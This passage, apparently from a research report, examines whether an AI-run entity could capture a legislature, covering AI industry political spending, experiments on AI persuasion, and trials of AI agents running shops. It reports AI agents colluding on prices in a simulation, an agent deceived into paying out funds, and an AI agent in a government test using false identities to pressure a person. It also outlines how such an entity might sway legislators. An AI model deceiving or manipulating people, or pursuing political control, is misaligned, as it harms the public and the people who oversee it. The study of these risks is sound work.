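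The August survey also found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, or people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main goal requires Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws. Congress has not done so, despite repeated attempts by Republicans and the White House.

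| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | A second push by Republicans in Congress | Failed |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband grants | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law |
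| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules displace conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill limiting new state duties on AI developers | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

A month before Leading the Future was formed, the Senate voted almost unanimously against a complete ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The network therefore began with almost no support in the Senate for such a ban. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covers the second attempt at preemption.

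Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan made a more modest attempt with the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first draft in June. The bill they introduced in July covers only developers that train the largest models. It would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents.

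The election then gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version in which the federal rules would be a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Three days after Trahan's summary, the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to preserve the states' authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

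After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". This threshold helps anyone who wants to stop a federal safety law, but it also hinders Leading the Future, which needs a federal law to override state laws. If Congress does nothing, the states remain free to regulate. The East India Company was usually better placed, because it already held powers and only had to stop Parliament from taking them away.

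Industry pressure has had more visible results in the states. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notice requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had ruled when the governor signed the replacement, so the threat of losing in court may have influenced lawmakers. They may also have decided for themselves that the first version was impractical.

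In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House pressed him to drop it, and he did. This is evidence of pressure from the president's staff, who shared the industry's aim, but not necessarily of lobbying by companies. Fiefia then campaigned openly against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate. He plans to reintroduce the bill, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

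In Connecticut, a trade association for technology companies opposed the state's AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it, but he signed it. These three states are too few to show how often industry pressure works, and reporters are more likely to notice a dramatic retreat than a small change in a committee's draft.

### Registered lobbying

Lobbying by AI companies grew quickly in the same period, from a low base. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent another $2.11 million in the third quarter and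 OpenAI another $1.53 million, for nine-month totals of about $5.6 million and $3.8 million.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Totals for groups of companies are less reliable. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog organisation POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for that quarter, 61 per cent more than a year before, but the amounts in the three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method.

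Ansolabehere and colleagues found that interest groups spent more on lobbying Congress than on elections. The newer AI companies and their leaders have done the opposite. Anthropic gave Public First Action more than three times as much in February as it spent on registered lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2026, more than six times what OpenAI spent on registered lobbying in those nine months, although the money was his own. But registered lobbying leaves out much of the work of influencing policy, including advertisements and the nonprofits' campaigns.

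The filings also list the subjects a company raised, but not what it asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company that lists a bill may support one clause and oppose the next, and that its spending does not show that it got its way. Two companies could report the same bill and the same spending while lobbying against each other.

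Nvidia's case is better documented. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months for permission to sell advanced chips in China. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The timing suggests the lobbying worked, though the administration may have had its own reasons. Like the Directors after 1833, Huang dealt with the executive and did not need a vote in the legislature. A year later, members of both parties were trying to attach stricter export controls to the annual defence bill.

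### Deterrence or backlash

A super PAC could lose elections and still get what it wants if it frightens other politicians. White told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the spending on Bores was mostly a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, made the same point to Rogelberg. Campaign filings would not show the effect of such a threat, as in Dal Bó's model, because legislators would respond by not introducing bills and by quietly dropping amendments.

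Politicians showed little sign of such fear in public. Lasher, Fiefia and Donalds all supported state AI rules during or after the campaigns. Ynet reports that 659 Democratic election advertisements mentioned data centres in this cycle, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told NDTV Profit that members would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters". But a legislator could attack data centres loudly and still avoid writing a safety law for AI developers because of what happened to Bores.

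The evidence for a backlash is strongest among the donors. After the Bores race, Brockman cancelled a further $25 million gift amid protests from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, an investor and the only named Democrat among Leading the Future's funders, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

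The spending also drew opponents. Public First and Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC backed by technology workers, set out to counter Leading the Future, much as a rival bidder enters in the auction model. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

It is much harder to show that the money turned voters against the candidates who received it. The polls asked about AI and data centres, not campaign finance, and the swing to the Democrats reached states where AI groups had spent little. White argues that Fairshake's losses have reduced lawmakers' fear of the crypto industry. Even before those losses, that fear was not enough to pass the industry's most important bill, the CLARITY Act. According to International Business Times UK, the bill stalled in September 2026 because it could not get 60 votes in the Senate, partly over concern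 about Trump's own crypto interests.

Researchers could get better evidence of causation by comparing members from equally safe seats with similar records on AI, only some of whom received a network's money or faced its attacks, and checking whether their votes and bills later diverged. They would need to measure each member's position before the spending began, because both networks chose candidates who already agreed with them. Researchers cannot yet make this comparison for the members elected in November, who do not take office until January 2027.

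The kind of backlash these donors faced would be a weaker check on an AI-run entity. Brockman had employees who objected, and Conway had standing among Democrats to protect. A company run by software might have no staff, so only its customers and suppliers would be left to object.

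## Experiments on persuasion and on access to legislators

Campaign records cannot show what the AI companies' money achieved, because the donors chose whom to support. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who receives a message or request, so any later difference between the groups comes from either the message or request itself or chance. Most experiments on AI persuasion have used members of the public, whom an AI-run entity might want to reach because they elect legislators and write to them. Experiments on legislators and their staff have measured replies, meetings and public positions.

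### What a shift in points means

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100. Some then chat with an AI system instructed to persuade them, while a control group has a neutral conversation or none, and everyone rates the proposal again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. A ten-point effect is a difference in average agreement, and the share of participants who changed sides may be more or less than a tenth. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the proposal, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 goes from opposing it to supporting it.

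Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025) reports an experiment from late summer 2024 in which more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of them. Vargiu and Nai's commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), puts the effect at about two to three points, more than political advertising achieves on average. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate hardly moved. Opponents moved by roughly two to four points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, but seldom enough to change how they planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist, said the chatbot made people feel warmer towards the other candidate without changing their view of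 their own.

The effects were larger elsewhere. Before the national elections of 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and opponents moved by about ten points. Chats about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had effects of at least ten points. Most Americans had probably settled their opinion of Trump long before 2024, and few had thought as hard about psychedelics. Opinion on a bill to take powers back from an AI-run entity would also be less settled, at least until the parties took sides on it.

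### Many facts, some of them wrong

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, who talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues for an average of nine minutes. They varied the model's size and training, the information it had about the participant, and the style of argument in its instructions.

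An instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to participants' moral values were less effective than that simpler instruction. Across styles, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

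Bigger models were more persuasive, but later training mattered more. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive, then sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. An AI-run entity could therefore obtain a persuasive system without depending on a leading AI company, which might refuse to help.

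Hackenburg and colleagues also used an AI model to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims made under those settings were inaccurate.

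The false claims do not seem to have been especially persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. David Rand, who worked on both the Nature and the Science studies, told Science News that a chatbot that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones.

Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself adds. In the Science study, talking with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In three experiments with 4,829 people, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written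 messages alone shifted opinion, even on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

Both studies that tested tailoring found little benefit from it. This weakens the common fear of messages designed for each voter's psychology.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were good at persuasion. In three of the paper's four experiments, humans and AI models argued by text with online participants about ten British policy proposals. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by about 13 points relative to a neutral chat.

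| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the debaters several advantages. The group, which included four world champions, chose the ten proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, and the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 in a like-for-like comparison, but their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

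The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When it was limited to the debaters' length and speed, the AI lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of information it can supply, not from better judgement of the listener. The experiment stopped humans from pasting in prepared text, which a real lobbyist could do, so a lobbyist with a good briefing pack might narrow the gap.

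Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

Of those who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with the various human groups. Many people probably had no firm view on these policy questions, which the debaters had picked because they expected to win people over.

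When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After one month, about a third of the effect had remained in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, and 36 to 42 per cent in the Science study. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Fading protects a legislature less than it protects settled public opinion, because legislators vote on a known day and an AI-run entity could time its messages for the week before.

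### From opinion to action

The fourth experiment measured charitable giving. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Those who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more than those who had had an unrelated chat, and those who had talked with an AI gave about 21p more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The participants gave real money, but giving away part of an unexpected £1 is weak evidence of how people would decide on a large donation or a vote.

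Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people would sign a political petition after talking with an AI. Each of 14,779 adults in the UK discussed one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, and then had the chance to sign it with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The larger effect means about 20 more signatures for every 100 participants.

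The AI versions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition and increased signing mainly among people who already did.

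An AI-run entity that wanted to pressure legislators might therefore do better to find sympathisers and get them to act than to convert opponents. The resulting letters and signatures would come from real constituents, so software that detects machine-written mail might not catch them. The main obstacle is getting people's attention. Hackenburg's experiments used paid volunteers, and the researchers warn that few people may be willing to have such conversations outside a survey.

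### When people know they are talking to an AI

In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Participants in the Nature study knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but it still swayed them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Requiring AI systems to identify themselves would tell people something they may want to know, but it would probably do little to weaken the persuasion.

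People's opinion of the AI can matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who thought ChatGPT was politically biased were less persuaded when it tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a message from a campaign they disagreed with, sent by a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. This design can show whether people resent a campaign for using AI, but not whether they would resist the AI's arguments in a real conversation.

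If suspicion of bias is what weakens a message, a label naming the company that would profit from it may protect people better than a label saying a machine wrote it. Researchers would have to compare the two labels directly to find out.

### Do donors get better meetings?

Persuasion requires access, and campaign money may help to get it. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested this in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet some of its local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. Emails to a random third of the offices described the supporters as donors, and the rest described them as constituents. None of the emails said that the supporters had given to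 the member being asked.

| Most senior person offered | "Donors" | "Constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including the two above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Calling the visitors donors did not help them get a meeting, but it did help them meet somebody important. The percentages in the first row represent only eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but with such small numbers the true size of the advantage is uncertain.

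A meeting is also weak evidence of influence on a vote. Nine members co-sponsored the bill during the experiment, the same share in both groups, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman say they can conclude little from their results about how contributions affect legislation.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to local governments in five states and found no such advantage for donors. Officials are legally required to answer those requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet. Donors may get better treatment only where officials have that choice, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

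The visitors in the experiment in Congress benefited from having given to campaigns in general. This is worrying because an AI-run company, which cannot legally give to federal candidates, might get the same welcome by being known for funding a super PAC, especially if members feared that it would otherwise fund their opponents.

### Letters and advice to legislators

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators reply to AI-written mail. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, a model OpenAI released before ChatGPT, wrote new ones after training on theirs. The researchers then sent 32,398 student-written and AI-written emails to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

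The reply rates differed by only 2 per cent overall. They were almost identical on gun control and health, but the AI's letters did about 4 per cent worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI's letters contained obvious mistakes. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. Current models make fewer such mistakes, so their letters would probably be harder to spot.

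The replies show that the letters passed as human-written, but an office may reply politely to any plausible constituent without changing its position. Kreps told The Hill, in *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, that other research shows letters can influence which subjects legislators take up. That influence may have weakened since 2020, now that letters cost almost nothing to produce.

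Officials can discount mass mail more easily when it is repetitive. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its internet rules, including about seven million from one student's automated script. The manipulation was easy to detect because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, but a language model could make every comment different.

Policy advice from a lobbyist is harder to ignore than a form letter, but it may not change positions either. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), ran four experiments with three human lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists mostly supply free staff work to their allies. It also suggests that an AI could explain policy very well and still change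 few positions. However, the experiments measured public positions, so they could have missed extra work that legislators did for a cause they already supported.

### Would legislators be harder to persuade?

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could change a legislator's vote. Kreps and Kriner sent AI-written messages to legislators and counted the replies. Camp and colleagues measured legislators' positions, but the lobbyists in their study were human. Predicting votes from the experiments on the public therefore requires assuming that legislators react to an AI much as paid online participants do.

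Legislators could well be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments. In the contest with debaters, the AI talked with each participant alone for a median of 14 minutes. A legislator has staff who can check its claims, party leaders who want her vote, and rival lobbyists who can answer the next day. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* points out that legislators hear from so many people that it is very difficult to tell whether any one piece of information affected them. The AI's strength was the amount of information it supplied, and a busy office has little time to read it. CREDO's donors asked for only half an hour, and more than four-fifths of the offices did not offer them a meeting with even one senior official.

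Knowledge and trust may also protect legislators. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were all strangers to the participants, so an AI might not beat a lobbyist whom a legislator has known and trusted for years.

But legislators may be easier to influence on obscure subjects. A legislator may know as little about the technical clauses of a bill on AI as most members in the 1760s knew about India. She may rely on one assistant, and an entity could focus on persuading that assistant. A legislature is also small enough for an entity to spend heavily on each member. Tailoring had little effect on the public, but the researchers gave the AI only a participant's views and a few personal details. A legislator's votes, speeches and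 local employers are public, and an AI could use them to find an argument that suits her interests. It is unknown whether this would work better.

Even with legislators' consent, researchers would struggle to test the effect of AI-written arguments on votes, because legislatures are so small. Suppose they sent such arguments to half of the 435 members of the House before a vote that would otherwise split evenly. A simple comparison of the two halves would reliably detect an effect only if the arguments changed the votes of about 13 in every 100 members who received them. Researchers could detect smaller effects if they could predict most votes from party and past record. The simple comparison would probably not detect an effect on three in every 100 members. But if an entity sent the same arguments to the whole House, an effect of that size would change about 13 votes, enough to decide a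 close division.

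## AI-run businesses and AI in legislatures so far

To capture a legislature, an AI-run entity would need money it could spend as it chose and a way to reach the members. Since 2025, a few companies have let AI agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks such as ordering goods) run small shops. These trials are an early measure of how well software can earn and spend money. Legislators and their staff have also begun asking AI models for drafts and advice, which brings the software into their offices without any lobbying.

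### From a lunchroom fridge to a shop

Most of the trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. In 2025 it helped Anthropic put Claudius, a version of its model Claude, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models, had access to each item's cost, and reported to another agent, Seymour Cash, that acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

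Anthropic found that making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped most. The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

Both agents were easy to mislead. They were ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. During a vote on the chief executive's name, someone claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius accepted this and later announced that an employee, Mihir, had been elected the actual chief executive. The supervisors had to put Seymour Cash back in charge. Anyone who took over an AI-run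 entity this way could also direct its political spending, much as ministers gained votes inside the East India Company by buying its stock.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) and Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describe how Luna and people divided the work.

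| Task | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and hours | Signed the lease and supplied the money |
| Hiring | Advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and chose among them | Employed the workers legally and guaranteed their pay |
| Daily trading | Ordered goods, planned shifts, took customers' orders by telephone | Opened the shop, filled the shelves, watched for thieves |
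| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out |
| Supervision | Asked for help when stuck | Received automatic alerts when Luna broke its rules |

Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, claims that such businesses run without any human decision-makers, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). The dismissal that the company announced in August shows that this is exaggerated. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and looked for it only when Andon Labs staff told it to. Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which relays Time magazine's reading of the logs. Luna proposed dismissal only after a staff member asked it to consider whether the worker was "really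 the right fit", which Petersson conceded was a leading question.

Counting how often a person refuses an AI's proposals can mislead an investigator about who controls a business. In this episode, Andon Labs accepted Luna's final recommendation, which by that measure would make Luna look independent, but its staff had already steered Luna towards it. An investigator would need to see the staff's prompts as well as their approvals.

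Luna had more freedom over routine matters. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post by the shop's AI, describes the AI making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consulting its human "Board" about broken tools and strategic questions. This is the AI's own account, but its mistakes suggest that nobody was checking most of the orders. For example, it bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor.

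### The owner pays

Andon Market's balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months. *Entrepreneur* reported a $62,000 loss, probably mistaking the remaining balance for the amount lost. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop took in about $20,000 over that time, roughly what the AI cost.

The true loss is probably larger than the balance suggests. If all the takings went into the account, about $59,000 must have come out of it. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Five months' rent and the AI fees add up to $57,500, which would leave almost nothing for stock or wages, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs separately. An entity that needs its owner's money to stay open cannot fund a political campaign for long unless the owner consents.

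Some of the losses came from bad management. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Two doctors who visited in June exchanged emails for about two weeks to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. A visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers, according to a report linked in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

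Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks, when novelty alone could have drawn a crowd. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

The founders wanted to find faults rather than earn a living, and a different owner might get better results. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which made it behave like a friend instead of a trader. Petersson says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. If he is right, part of the weakness comes from the developers' choices, and a company could train a model to be more ruthless in business.

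Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, where an agent manages a vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites the company's estimate that a good human strategy would end with about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which three recent models ran competing machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182. That figure is not directly comparable to the $63,000 estimate because competition probably lowered everyone's profits.

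The models in that test began to co-ordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Rival AI-run entities might break an agreement to resist a law in the same way, but a simulated market for snacks is only weak evidence about political alliances.

### Agents with money of their own

An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, since anyone with the digital key to a wallet can spend what is in it. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a social media chatbot set up by the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey. In 2024 Marc Andreessen, later one of the main donors to Leading the Future, sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. An anonymous developer then created a joke currency based on the chatbot's posts, and its market value briefly passed $1 billion. The chatbot's share was worth over $1 million on paper. But Ayrey controlled the wallet and chose which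 posts to publish, so he could have stopped any spending he disliked.

Freysa, an agent launched in November 2024, had more direct control of its funds and could spend them without a person's approval. Its developers gave it a pot of cryptocurrency, instructed it never to pay the money out, and charged people to try to persuade it otherwise. After 481 failed attempts, someone won about $47,000 by persuading it that the function for sending money was for receiving it.

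The published accounts of these shops and agents don't describe any of them donating to a politician, lobbying or contacting a legislator, and there appears to be no documented case of any AI-run business doing so. The shops' known dealings with public bodies were routine, such as Luna arranging rubbish collection and Swedish labour inspectors approving the café. However, in a UK government test in 2026, an AI agent used false identities to pressure a real person.

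The shops had little reason to enter politics, because no legislature was threatening them and they had no profits to protect. Their absence from politics is poor evidence of how a large entity would act if it faced a bill that would take away its powers. The shops also operated on a far smaller scale. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action was about a thousand times Andon Market's revenue over five months.

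The trials are more informative about particular abilities. They show that current agents can choose suppliers and recruit staff, but also that the agents fail to keep to their own rules and accept strangers' claims too readily. A larger business could have the same faults with more money at risk, or it could afford specialised agents and human checks that prevent them. A shop is also an unusually hard test because it depends on deliveries and on staff turning up. An entirely online business would probably be easier for an agent to run.

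None of the trials has lasted long enough to test durability. If Andon Market kept losing money at the rate of its first five months, it would run out in about eight months, but its lease runs for three years. The East India Company could wait for a friendlier minister and keep bargains made years earlier. Nobody has yet shown that an AI-run business can do either, and its owner may replace the underlying model several times a year, which could make both harder.

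It is also unclear whether an agent would resist losing control. Lichtenberg describes a test in which a journalist told another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to shut itself down and give control to a human. Vendo refused, but a properly managed agent should refuse such an order from a stranger, and Andon Labs could have switched Vendo off. A better test would have the owner give the order.

### AI in legislators' offices

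An AI model can influence a law without donating to anyone if a legislator asks it for help. The model selects which facts and objections to include and what wording to suggest, and a legislator who wants a summary may not expect it to favor one side. If many offices use the same model, they can all receive the same selection at once, and no lobbying register will record it.

The US Congress adopted AI tools quickly. In January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written from his short instruction. That spring the House's administrative office obtained 40 licences for staff to try ChatGPT. In 2024 it barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because of concerns about leaks, but in September 2025 the Speaker announced a trial of Copilot for up to 6,000 staff. These figures count people who had permission to use the tools and don't measure how often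 a model's wording reached a bill.

Suppliers have reasons to offer this help cheaply. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government, including Congress, for $1. The offer resembles Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy, except that a general AI model can help any office on any subject. Anthropic may simply have wanted future customers, but it also lobbies Congress, whose staff it was offering to help with research.

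In the UK, Luke Evans used ChatGPT to write part of a Commons speech in December 2022. By September 2025 Tom Tugendhat was mocking colleagues for opening with "I rise to speak", an American phrase that he attributed to ChatGPT. The phrase is weak evidence of ChatGPT use, since members also copy one another. Ministers have a tool, Parlex, which searches old debates to help officials predict how members will react to a policy. An AI-run entity could build a similar tool, because the debates are public.

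The clearest case of AI writing a law comes from Brazil. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The draft included provisions he had not asked for, such as a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter. His colleagues passed it unanimously before he told them that ChatGPT had drafted it. He said they would not even have voted on it if they had known. The law was local and harmless, but the case shows that a chamber can pass provisions added by a model without its members knowing where they came from. At the national level, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has used its own AI tools, called Ulysses, mainly to sort bills and public comments.

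The United Arab Emirates went further in April 2025, when its cabinet approved an office to build an AI system that would link laws to court rulings and public services and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected the system to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. The country's Federal National Council has only an advisory role, so anyone who influenced the system would be influencing the executive, as the East India Company's Directors did after 1833. Rulers could still reject the system's suggestions, but they would have less time to examine each one if lawmaking sped up as planned.

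### Slant in the answers

Several studies have found a political slant in AI models. In *More Human than Human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) had ChatGPT answer political questions as itself and then as a supporter of different parties. Its ordinary answers were closer to those it gave as a supporter of the Democrats in the United States, Labour in Britain and Lula in Brazil. But Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models often answer differently when they can write freely instead of choosing from a list. A questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a legislator would get, and a general lean to the left does not show that a model would favour a company.

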